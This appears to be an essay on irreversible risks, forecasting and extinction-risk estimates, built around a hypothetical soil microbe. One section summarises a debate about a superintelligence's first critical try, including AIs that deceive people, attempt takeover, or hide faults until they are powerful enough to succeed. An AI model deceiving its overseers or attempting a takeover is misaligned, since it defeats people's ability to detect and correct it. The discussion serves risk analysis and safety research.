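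Bostrom is right that nobody can do without prediction, but most of the predictions he has in mind are modest. A government that trains soil scientists is betting that soil science will be useful, which is much safer than betting on the state of the soil in 2060. Crow and Sarewitz could accept this and still refuse to plan around detailed forecasts. But they concede more in their own list, where they ask institutions to respond "in a timely manner". Wiener's warning applies here, because if the time to respond runs out before anyone notices the harm, only a prediction could have prompted a response.

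Bostrom also argued that predictability comes in degrees and need not fall steadily with time. A traveller's location may be hard to predict an hour into her journey but easy to predict after five hours, when she will have arrived. Similarly, ecologists might have no idea which fields the microbe will reach in its first year but be fairly confident that it will reach most suitable soil within fifty years. Ruling out a single scenario is also a kind of prediction. He placed humanity somewhere between full knowledge and total ignorance, although philosophers who worry about cluelessness would put it closer to ignorance about very distant effects.

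How far ahead people can see is partly an empirical question, and there is surprisingly little evidence on it. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead, to help his employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, decide how much to rely on such forecasts when making grants. He found it hard to learn much from them because the forecasts were often too vague to be judged right or wrong, rarely gave probabilities, and in most cases had no simple baseline for comparison.

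The missing baseline matters because accuracy scores can mislead without one. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the events happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who says 5% every time will score 0.0475, which looks excellent even though the forecaster has shown no ability to tell one case from another.

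The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues avoided several of these problems in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They examined probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. To give forecasters a fair chance, they chose two subjects that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and national borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the shorter forecasts.

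This supports Bostrom's view that predictability depends on the subject, and it counts against Wildavsky's impression that nobody ever foresees anything important. It is less encouraging for anyone deciding about the microbe. By 1988, experts on nuclear weapons had four decades of cases to study, and a country usually needs years of visible work to get a bomb. No ecologist has watched even one microbe of this kind spread across a continent. The company would do better to ask for short forecasts that somebody can soon check, such as how much the native fungi in a greenhouse will decline in one season. If ecologists keep getting those wrong, the company would have little reason to trust their forecasts for the next fifty years.

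### The dispute over the first critical try

AI researchers have argued for years about how much people can learn from a safe trial. They call an attempt critical if nobody could try again after it failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be a critical attempt. In a 2026 essay, he argued that experiments on weaker AIs may not prepare people for it, and he took several of his examples from outside AI.

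NASA landed Viking 1 on Mars in 1976. Because nobody could go there to repair it, the engineers designed the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to manage its ageing battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers could still write a correction, but the lander could no longer receive it, and nobody ever regained contact.

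Viking 1 shows how a means of repair can fail along with the thing it is supposed to repair. It is weaker evidence that trial results do not carry over to real use, because testing the update on a copy of the lander might well have caught the error. A better example is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded as the engine restarted. NASA had no way to reproduce those months of weightlessness on Earth, even though it could test a probe in a vacuum chamber.

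Yudkowsky argued that AI has a worse version of this problem. Researchers can safely experiment only on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone, and an AI strong enough to do so may behave differently because it can work out that it would succeed. He compared this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they could be trusted with a billion. The trial differs from the real attempt partly because it is safe. This is also true of the microbe in its greenhouse, where the walls that keep it in also keep out the wind, the wild soil and most of the organisms it would meet outside.

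Several researchers had objected to earlier versions of this argument. Paul Christiano, who works on keeping AI aligned with human intentions, thought that Yudkowsky often went from saying that people must succeed on the first critical try to saying that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected them to learn a lot. Sam Marks pointed out that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch and correct the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly said that people might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from the attempt.

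Yudkowsky denied ever thinking that earlier trials were useless. He wrote that Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without the lessons of previous probes, but complained that NASA had not learned enough. So both sides accept that some failures would be final and that people can learn from the others. They disagree about how much of what people learn will apply when failure would be final.

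A simple model shows why so much depends on this. Suppose the first superintelligence would have n serious faults if nobody ran any experiments. Experiments on weaker AIs reveal each fault with probability c, and engineers repair every fault they find. Each remaining fault has a probability f of being fatal. If the faults are independent, then

P(survival) = (1 − (1 − c) × f)ⁿ

Suppose an AI has 20 faults, experiments have an independent 90% chance of revealing each one, and any fault they miss is fatal. The chance of survival is then about 12%. People would have learned a great deal, as Christiano and Carlsmith say, but not enough, as Yudkowsky says. The chance of survival would rise to 82% if experiments had a 99% chance of revealing each fault, or if each missed fault had only a one in ten chance of being fatal, perhaps because most faults made the AI clumsy rather than hostile.

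The model leaves out Yudkowsky's greatest worry, that some faults might appear only once an AI is powerful enough to take over. For those faults, c would be close to zero however many experiments people ran. If one such fault were certain to be fatal, the chance of survival would also be close to zero, even if engineers had repaired the other 19. This makes Marks's point very important, because if attempts at deception appear early and clumsily, researchers can find a fault they would otherwise miss.

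Yudkowsky's examples show that lessons can fail to carry over, but not how often they do. Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and the landing worked. Another of his cases was the fall of France in 1940, after French generals had prepared using the lessons of the First World War. But the German attack was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. Having only one try means that a failure can't be undone, but it doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that NASA's engineers understood physics far better than anyone understands what goes on inside an AI. If he is right, there is less reason to expect lessons from weaker AIs to carry over, though that still doesn't give us a value for c.

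### A test for a trial

Anyone who proposes a trial before an irreversible step can ask whether the trial is similar enough to the real thing, is well enough contained, and happens early enough.

Similarity comes first because a trial teaches nothing useful without it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all mathematical theories of learning assume a learner can recover from any error. In their example, a learner must choose between two actions, one leading to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low rewards. With no other information, it can find out which is which only by choosing. Their solution is for the learner to ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and rely on its own experience in familiar ones. They assume that experience carries over less reliably as situations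 become less alike.

Nobody has released such a microbe before, so nobody can advise the company from experience. It can rely only on how closely the trial resembles a release. It could list every way the two differ, such as area, duration, weather and neighbouring organisms, and ask whether a serious harm could depend on each difference. Mars Observer would have passed most items on such a list but failed on its eleven months of weightlessness.

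A trial is contained enough if people could undo its worst plausible result. The five questions about repairing a mistake also apply to the trial. A trial is early enough if the results arrive while people are still able and willing to act on them. Before 1986, Soviet specialists had calculated how a reactor like the one at Chernobyl could explode, but the authorities thought the technical fix too expensive for such a risk and relied on written instructions. Longer trials would reveal slower harms, but farmers would lose harvests while they waited. Economists study this kind of trade-off with models of learning by doing and learning by waiting.

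For the microbe, these requirements conflict:

| Trial | Similar enough? | Contained enough? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pots in a laboratory | Only for direct effects on a crop | Yes | Yes, for quick harms |
| Sealed greenhouse with soils from many regions | For competition with native microbes, but not for spread | Yes, if staff sterilise the soil afterwards | Yes, for harms that appear within a few years |
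| Open field, using a strain that needs a rare chemical | For weather and farming, but not for spread | Probably, unless a mutant stops needing the chemical | Yes, for harms that appear within a few years |
| Remote island, using the real microbe | For most things, including spread | Doubtful, because birds and boats could carry it away | Only if it stays on the island |

The greenhouse and the dependent strain would work well together because each covers something the other misses. If native fungi died in the greenhouse, the company would learn that it should not go ahead before releasing the real microbe. If nothing went wrong in either trial, it would still not know what the real microbe does over several decades as it spreads through unmonitored soil. The island trial would come closest to showing that, but if the microbe escaped from the island, the trial itself would have released it.

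## Estimating the chance of a mistake that has never happened

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but the company with the soil microbe has no past releases to count. The engineers who warned about the *Challenger* space shuttle had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The company still has to decide whether to release the microbe, and if it keeps the microbe in the laboratory, some farmers will go on having poor harvests. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing risks in public debate, argues that people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts.

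### Two calculations from Los Alamos

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth, and that these might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. As Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told his superior and ordered further calculations. The physicists concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first test in 1945 proved them right.

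In 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a report. A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gains would come mainly from collisions between nitrogen nuclei, and the main loss from hot electrons, which radiate energy away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. Even so, they found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have produced those. The physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument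 was complex and had little experimental support.

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, Los Alamos detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6 did. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

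The designers' range of 4 to 8 megatons may have been a fair allowance for errors in the quantities they had included, but it could not cover a reaction they had left out. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere. That is slightly unfair to the 1946 report, which exaggerated the danger on purpose to find a safe limit, while the designers of Castle Bravo were estimating the most likely yield. Deliberate exaggeration allows for many small errors, but it is much less protection against a powerful reaction that nobody has thought of, like the one the designers missed in 1954.

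### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Suppose the company's ecologists calculate that the microbe has a one in a billion chance of ruining soils nearly everywhere. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a figure like this is only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the chance of disaster is the chance that X happens and the argument is sound, plus the chance that X happens and the argument is flawed. Writing each part as a conditional probability gives

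P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The ecologists have supplied only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance that their analysis contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. The ecologists could refine their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, and the company's real estimate would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case: the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the chance of the Large Hadron Collider creating a disastrous black hole was below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small says almost nothing about the total risk, because the chance of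 an error somewhere in the analysis is so much larger.

To gauge how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked first at retractions of biomedical papers. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical model gave an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that a patient's life may depend on their arithmetic. These figures are only a rough guide because none of them comes from safety assessments, but they suggest that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic for a long analysis.

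The same paper divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. At Castle Bravo the theory was adequate and the model was wrong. A calculation can fail even when both are right: a standard search routine in the programming language Java contained an error for nine years before anyone noticed, because it appeared only with very large lists. If the calculations can be treated as independent of the rest, then

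P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

For the microbe, someone might put these at 99%, 95% and 99.9%. Their product is about 94%, which leaves a 6% chance of a flaw. I expect the model to be the weakest part in ecology, because modellers have to decide which of thousands of soil organisms to leave out.

P(X | not A) is harder to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

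| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 6% | 1 in a million | 1 in 16 million |
| 6% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

A reasonable starting point is what the company should have believed before it saw the analysis, since a worthless analysis gives it no new information. That is still a judgement, but critics can argue with it. An activity can also be safe even if the analysis of it is flawed. Before a collider at Brookhaven in New York opened, physicists considered whether it might create a particle that would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. They reasoned that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars, and put the risk at less than 2 in a billion a year.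 Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

The argument did have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. They corrected for this using the ages of planets and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the earlier limit. Ord and colleagues rightly present the episode as a warning about flawed arguments, although in this case the corrected estimate supported the original conclusion.

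Extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a stated risk of 50% as raise it, but a stated risk of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall. A more worrying objection is that the method would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with a disaster, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel. They do not cancel for the microbe, because it multiplies, spreads and competes with organisms that crops need. The three also allowed for the chance that their own argument was wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was, and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure.

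The company can reduce the second term by finding another argument for safety that does not depend on the first. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws were independent, both would fail only once in a million cases, and the total risk would fall to about 1 in 500 million. But if one flaw in ten affected both arguments, perhaps because all the ecologists had learned the same theory, the total risk would be about one in ten million. Hiring a second team from the same department would therefore add little protection. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk, another try to show that it is real, and each criticise the other's work.

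### Whether the risk has been rising

The fourth premise of the argument for planning ahead is that failures beyond correction become more likely or more severe as technology grows more powerful. To test it, one needs to know how much danger people were in before. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, derived a limit from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ a year, the survival formula for a locked-in regime simplifies to

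P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so the risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, they would have had a 10% chance. Applying this weaker 10% standard to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, gives a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the figure Rodriguez used in her study of recovery.

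Survivorship bias may affect this calculation, since a species that died out early could never have done it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the bias by supposing that humans had to pass some further stage, such as language or writing, before they could study their own past. If the natural risk were very high, most lineages would die out before reaching that stage, and most of those that reached it would have done so unusually fast. Their histories would therefore be short, unlike ours. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias loosens the limits by less than a factor of two. The argument fails only if science takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, with practically no chance of arriving early. The researchers considered this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

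These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. The same formula gives only a weak limit for nuclear weapons, because people would have had about a 10% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945 even if the risk of extinction had been 1 in 35 every year. There is no record for the example microbe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought that man-made extinction risks probably exceed natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the strictest limit on natural risk. This comparison depends mostly on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is an assumption.

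The best-known estimates for the present are those of the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked on both *Probing the Improbable* and the study of natural extinction. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from various sources over the next hundred years. Four years later, Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, reviewed what had changed:

| Source | Estimate in the book | Direction by 2024 | Some of his reasons |
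|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | Emissions well below the worst scenario; extreme warming less likely |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | Russia's invasion of Ukraine; a probable arms race; less funding for work on arms control |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Unclear | Faster vaccines, but little spending on defences after Covid |
| AI with goals that conflict with human interests | 1 in 10 | Unclear | More attention from governments, but a race between large companies |

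Toby Ord gave no new figures for existential risk because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his request that readers not treat the figures as objective or precise, but raises the concern that people will anchor on them anyway. One of Ord's more hopeful observations about AI was that language models were not inherently agents. This has become much less reassuring since 2024, because developers now routinely run them as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

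If the four risks are independent, they add up to about 13% over the century. The strictest natural limit, 1 in 14,000 a year, comes to about 0.7% over the same period. This looks like a large rise, though the comparison is imperfect because Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe and the natural limit covers only extinction. More importantly, nearly all of the rise comes from pandemics and AI, where there is far less history to go on. Climate change and nuclear war together account for only 0.2%. Someone who accepts Ord's figures should accept premise 4, but the figures largely express his belief in that premise and are only weak independent evidence for it.

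His review also shows that an estimate of danger can change without the danger itself changing. Emissions turned out lower than the worst scenario partly because people acted, and that did reduce the risk. But climate scientists also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from between 1.5°C and 4.5°C to between 2.5°C and 4°C. They had learned that some of the worst possibilities were less likely than they had feared, though the climate was no less sensitive than before.

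### The urn of inventions

Estimates for particular dangers leave out those from technologies nobody has invented yet. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, but people have no way to undo an invention once they have made it.

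Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Before physicists studied the matter, they could not have known that making one would be so much harder.

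Bostrom also described black balls that involve no malice. These are technologies with a hidden danger, which even people who were cooperating well would go ahead with because they wrongly expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. The microbe could be one of these. His own example, an atmosphere that a bomb really could ignite, fits less well. If better calculations had shown the Manhattan Project's leaders a 1% risk that would take ten years to resolve, they might still have tested the bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first.

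Bostrom defined "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over ten years. People would probably recover from this, so it falls well short of an existential catastrophe. The hypothesis could therefore be true without supporting the premise that some failures are irreversible. Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He used it mainly to explore the case for much stronger policing and global governance.

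In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom conjectured that unless efforts at scientific and technological development effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the technological completion conjecture. He reasoned that even a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and understanding improve, until it takes only a tiny effort. If he is right and the urn contains a black ball, somebody will eventually draw it. But the conjecture doesn't specify when, and people may obtain a capability without using it. The order of inventions would still matter, since a safe way to kill the microbe would be much more useful if it came first.

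Bostrom himself noted that the conjecture could fail if a possible technology were too difficult to develop however long people tried, or if they simply never developed it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks that most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are too many ways to arrange matter and information for anyone to search. The conjecture could still largely hold, because it is about capabilities, and many different technologies could provide the same one. But a disastrous technology that depends on one very unusual arrangement of molecules might never be discovered, which would be a welcome exception.

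Nielsen had two deeper criticisms of the hypothesis. The first is that people cannot test it in the usual way, because it concerns all future technologies, and even a civilisation's self-destruction would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. The second is that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials. In terms of the urn, a ball's colour can change depending on which balls people have already drawn, so there may be no fixed number of black balls to estimate.

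Nielsen nevertheless took the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt whether open, aggressive basic research should continue for ever. He imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in grains of magnesium, though he had made only basic checks of the chemistry. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would find the idea absurd until they understood a good deal of chemistry. After that, any of them could start a fire that might consume everything in its path. He also argued that an easy disaster could be possible even though none has occurred naturally. Natural processes try possibilities at random and have covered only a tiny fraction of them, while engineers search with a purpose. The company's engineers similarly chose a combination of genes because it would help the microbe thrive, so the long survival of natural soils is weak evidence that this particular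 combination is safe.

### How small risks accumulate

A risk that seems tolerable for one year may be intolerable if it continues indefinitely. Under the same survival formula, a constant risk of 0.1% a year leaves about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a millennium, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Ord's four estimates, spread evenly over the century, come to about 0.14% a year, so the example is not far from his view of the present risk.

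The calculation assumes that the risk never changes, but how much of the future is at stake depends heavily on whether a period of high risk is temporary. The calculation also treats 0.1% a year as a known rate, when it is usually an average over several possibilities. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.2% a year or zero, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving a millennium is about 57%, because in half of the cases the risk is zero. People who compound a best guess over many centuries will therefore tend to be too pessimistic, even if the guess is right.

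Risks can also accumulate across decisions. If a regulator approves a thousand microbes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.1%. Each company sees only its own application and may think a one-in-a-million risk is very low, so somebody else has to consider how many applications there will be.

But it would be a mistake to count only the risks that technology adds. As Wildavsky described, people have become richer and safer together. Bostrom agrees that technology's overall effect so far has been overwhelmingly positive, with the world's population up about a thousandfold in ten thousand years. Wealth also helps against very large dangers. Ord notes that several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two.

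Ordinary statistics on health and safety can't show whether a rare disaster is becoming more likely. Suppose an invention saves a million lives every year but also carries a 0.1% annual risk of killing all eight billion people. On average it would kill eight million people a year, eight times as many as it saved. Yet there would be about a 90% chance of getting through the first century without the disaster. Historians would then correctly count a hundred million lives saved and have every reason to think the invention a triumph.

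Near misses provide more evidence than survival alone, although experts disagree about how to interpret them. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites prominent scholars of international security, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of war was always very low. The microbe's risk may be easier to estimate because researchers can also study small failures that never came close to disaster. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model that predicts a rare disaster also correctly predicts smaller, more common ones. If ecologists can calculate a one in a billion chance that the microbe will ruin soil everywhere, they should also be able to predict how often it will displace native fungi in a single pot. The company can test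 that prediction in a greenhouse full of pots.

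## Comparing collapse, stagnation and expansion

In the microbe example, the chance of permanent loss was 1 in 260. How much that risk matters depends on what would have happened without the microbe. If civilisation was going to end within a few centuries anyway, people could lose only those centuries. They could lose vastly more if their descendants would otherwise have lasted for billions of years and settled other stars.

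### Where civilisation might be heading

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom grouped possible futures into four families. Humanity might die out. It might go through recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. It might reach a plateau, where technology stops advancing at or somewhat above today's level. Or it might reach what he called posthumanity, a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life, for example by making lives far longer or the population far larger. People could reach it without altering their biology.

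Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, described four trajectories instead: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, and an astronomical trajectory in which civilisation expands beyond its home planet. The two lists fit together roughly like this:

| Future without the mistake | Bostrom's family | Baum and colleagues' trajectory | What the mistake could take away |
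|---|---|---|---|
| People soon die out anyway | Extinction | Catastrophe | The time they had left |
| Civilisation keeps falling and recovering | Recurrent collapse | Catastrophe | The remaining cycles, good and bad |
| Life stays much as it is | Plateau | Status quo | Perhaps hundreds of millions of years on Earth |
| New technology transforms life | Posthumanity | Technological transformation | Many more lives, or much longer and better ones |
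| Civilisation spreads through space | Posthumanity | Astronomical | The most of all |

Baum and colleagues and Bostrom all doubt that the present state can last. Baum and colleagues note that slow astronomical processes will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable whatever people do. Bostrom's reasons apply much sooner. If the Earth had formed one year ago, farming would have begun a little over a minute ago and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds ago. It would be a strange coincidence if people had reached their final condition in the middle of such rapid change. He calculated in 2007 that if the world economy kept growing at the rate of the previous fifty years, it would be almost 50 times larger by 2100.

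Technology could still level off later, but Bostrom found no physical law that would stop it. Difficulty alone would only delay people, as long as they could divide the work into manageable steps. A deliberate halt would have to cover every country and every secret laboratory for tens of thousands of years, and surveillance on that scale might itself change human life beyond recognition. He thought endless cycles of collapse were even less likely, because something would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone. If each cycle had a 5% chance of being the last, the chance of getting through 100 of them would be about 0.6%.

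These arguments work well over 100,000 years but are much weaker over 300. We also can't tell from them whether the present state will end in extinction or expansion. Bostrom allowed that a very stable government with extensive surveillance powers might preserve a plateau for a long time, which would be a form of lock-in.

### How an expansive future raises the stakes

An *expansive future* is one in which civilisation lasts a very long time and grows far beyond its present scale, possibly beyond Earth. Philosophers often explain why losing it would matter with a comparison that Derek Parfit made in 1984, retold in David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023). One war kills 99% of the world's people, and another kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill nearly eight billion people, and the second would kill about 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the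 second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed and end art, science and every unfinished project.

This assumes that the survivors of the first war would recover, which is likely but far from certain. *Rule high stakes in, not out*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), discusses another complication, raised by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. In standard population models, if a disaster destroys the same share of people and of everything else they need for production, the population is permanently reduced by that share. If Parfit's first war did this, the population would stay at 1% of what it would have been, and the two wars would be almost equally bad. Alexandrie and Eden warn that the models rest on questionable assumptions, but the result shows how much the difference between Parfit's two wars depends on a full recovery.

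Even if people never leave the Earth, a long plateau could contain 100,000 times as many lives as the whole past. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on an Earth-bound path, and *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion.

Expansion makes the numbers far larger. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from the energy of each, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The number of minds it could support at once is then

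10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

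The title refers to this cost of delay, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasts one billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. A delay of a few decades to test the microbe properly would be trivial by comparison.

Besides engineering, his estimates require that no other civilisation has taken the stars first, that the lives are worth living, and that people want to fill the space. Thorstad objects to the last condition because people have fewer children as countries get richer, and eventually too few to replace themselves, according to the summary by Mathers (2025) in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility is unlikely to last, since families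 that want more children will make up a growing share of the population, and that some people already hope to create vast numbers of digital minds. A huge population is therefore possible, but it is not the default outcome.

The expected number of future lives can be enormous even if civilisation will probably end early, because a small chance of a vast number of lives raises the average. Newberry estimated the expected number at about 10³⁰, or about 10²⁸ under extremely pessimistic assumptions about expansion. A one in a million chance of 10³⁶ lives would produce the larger figure by itself. Anyone who accepts that figure can argue that reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion would be worth a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. Getting such a large value from such a small reduction in risk is a reason to check the argument.

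### If the danger never falls

Surviving the microbe would not secure the future, because people would still have to survive every other danger, in this century and in all later ones. The argument leaves out those other dangers, but Thorstad's model, which extends Ord's, includes the ones in later centuries.

Suppose that every century civilisation survives has the same value, v, that each carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

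V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. This century's risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving it rises by fr. People who survive it have this century's value and then face the same future as before, so survival is worth

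v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The gain is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

fr × v/r = fv

The size of the risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, while halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v. Both gains equal 0.5v, or half the value of a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only v.

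In this model, a higher risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, although people who think the danger is great often expect it to. The value of removing a given share of the risk stays the same, and the value of removing a given number of percentage points falls. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk was 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it was 20%.

Thorstad then allowed later centuries to be worth more than this one. If the value grows in step with the number of centuries, removing a fraction f is worth fv/r. Cubic growth corresponds roughly to a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed in every direction. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth:

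| Value of the Nth century | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
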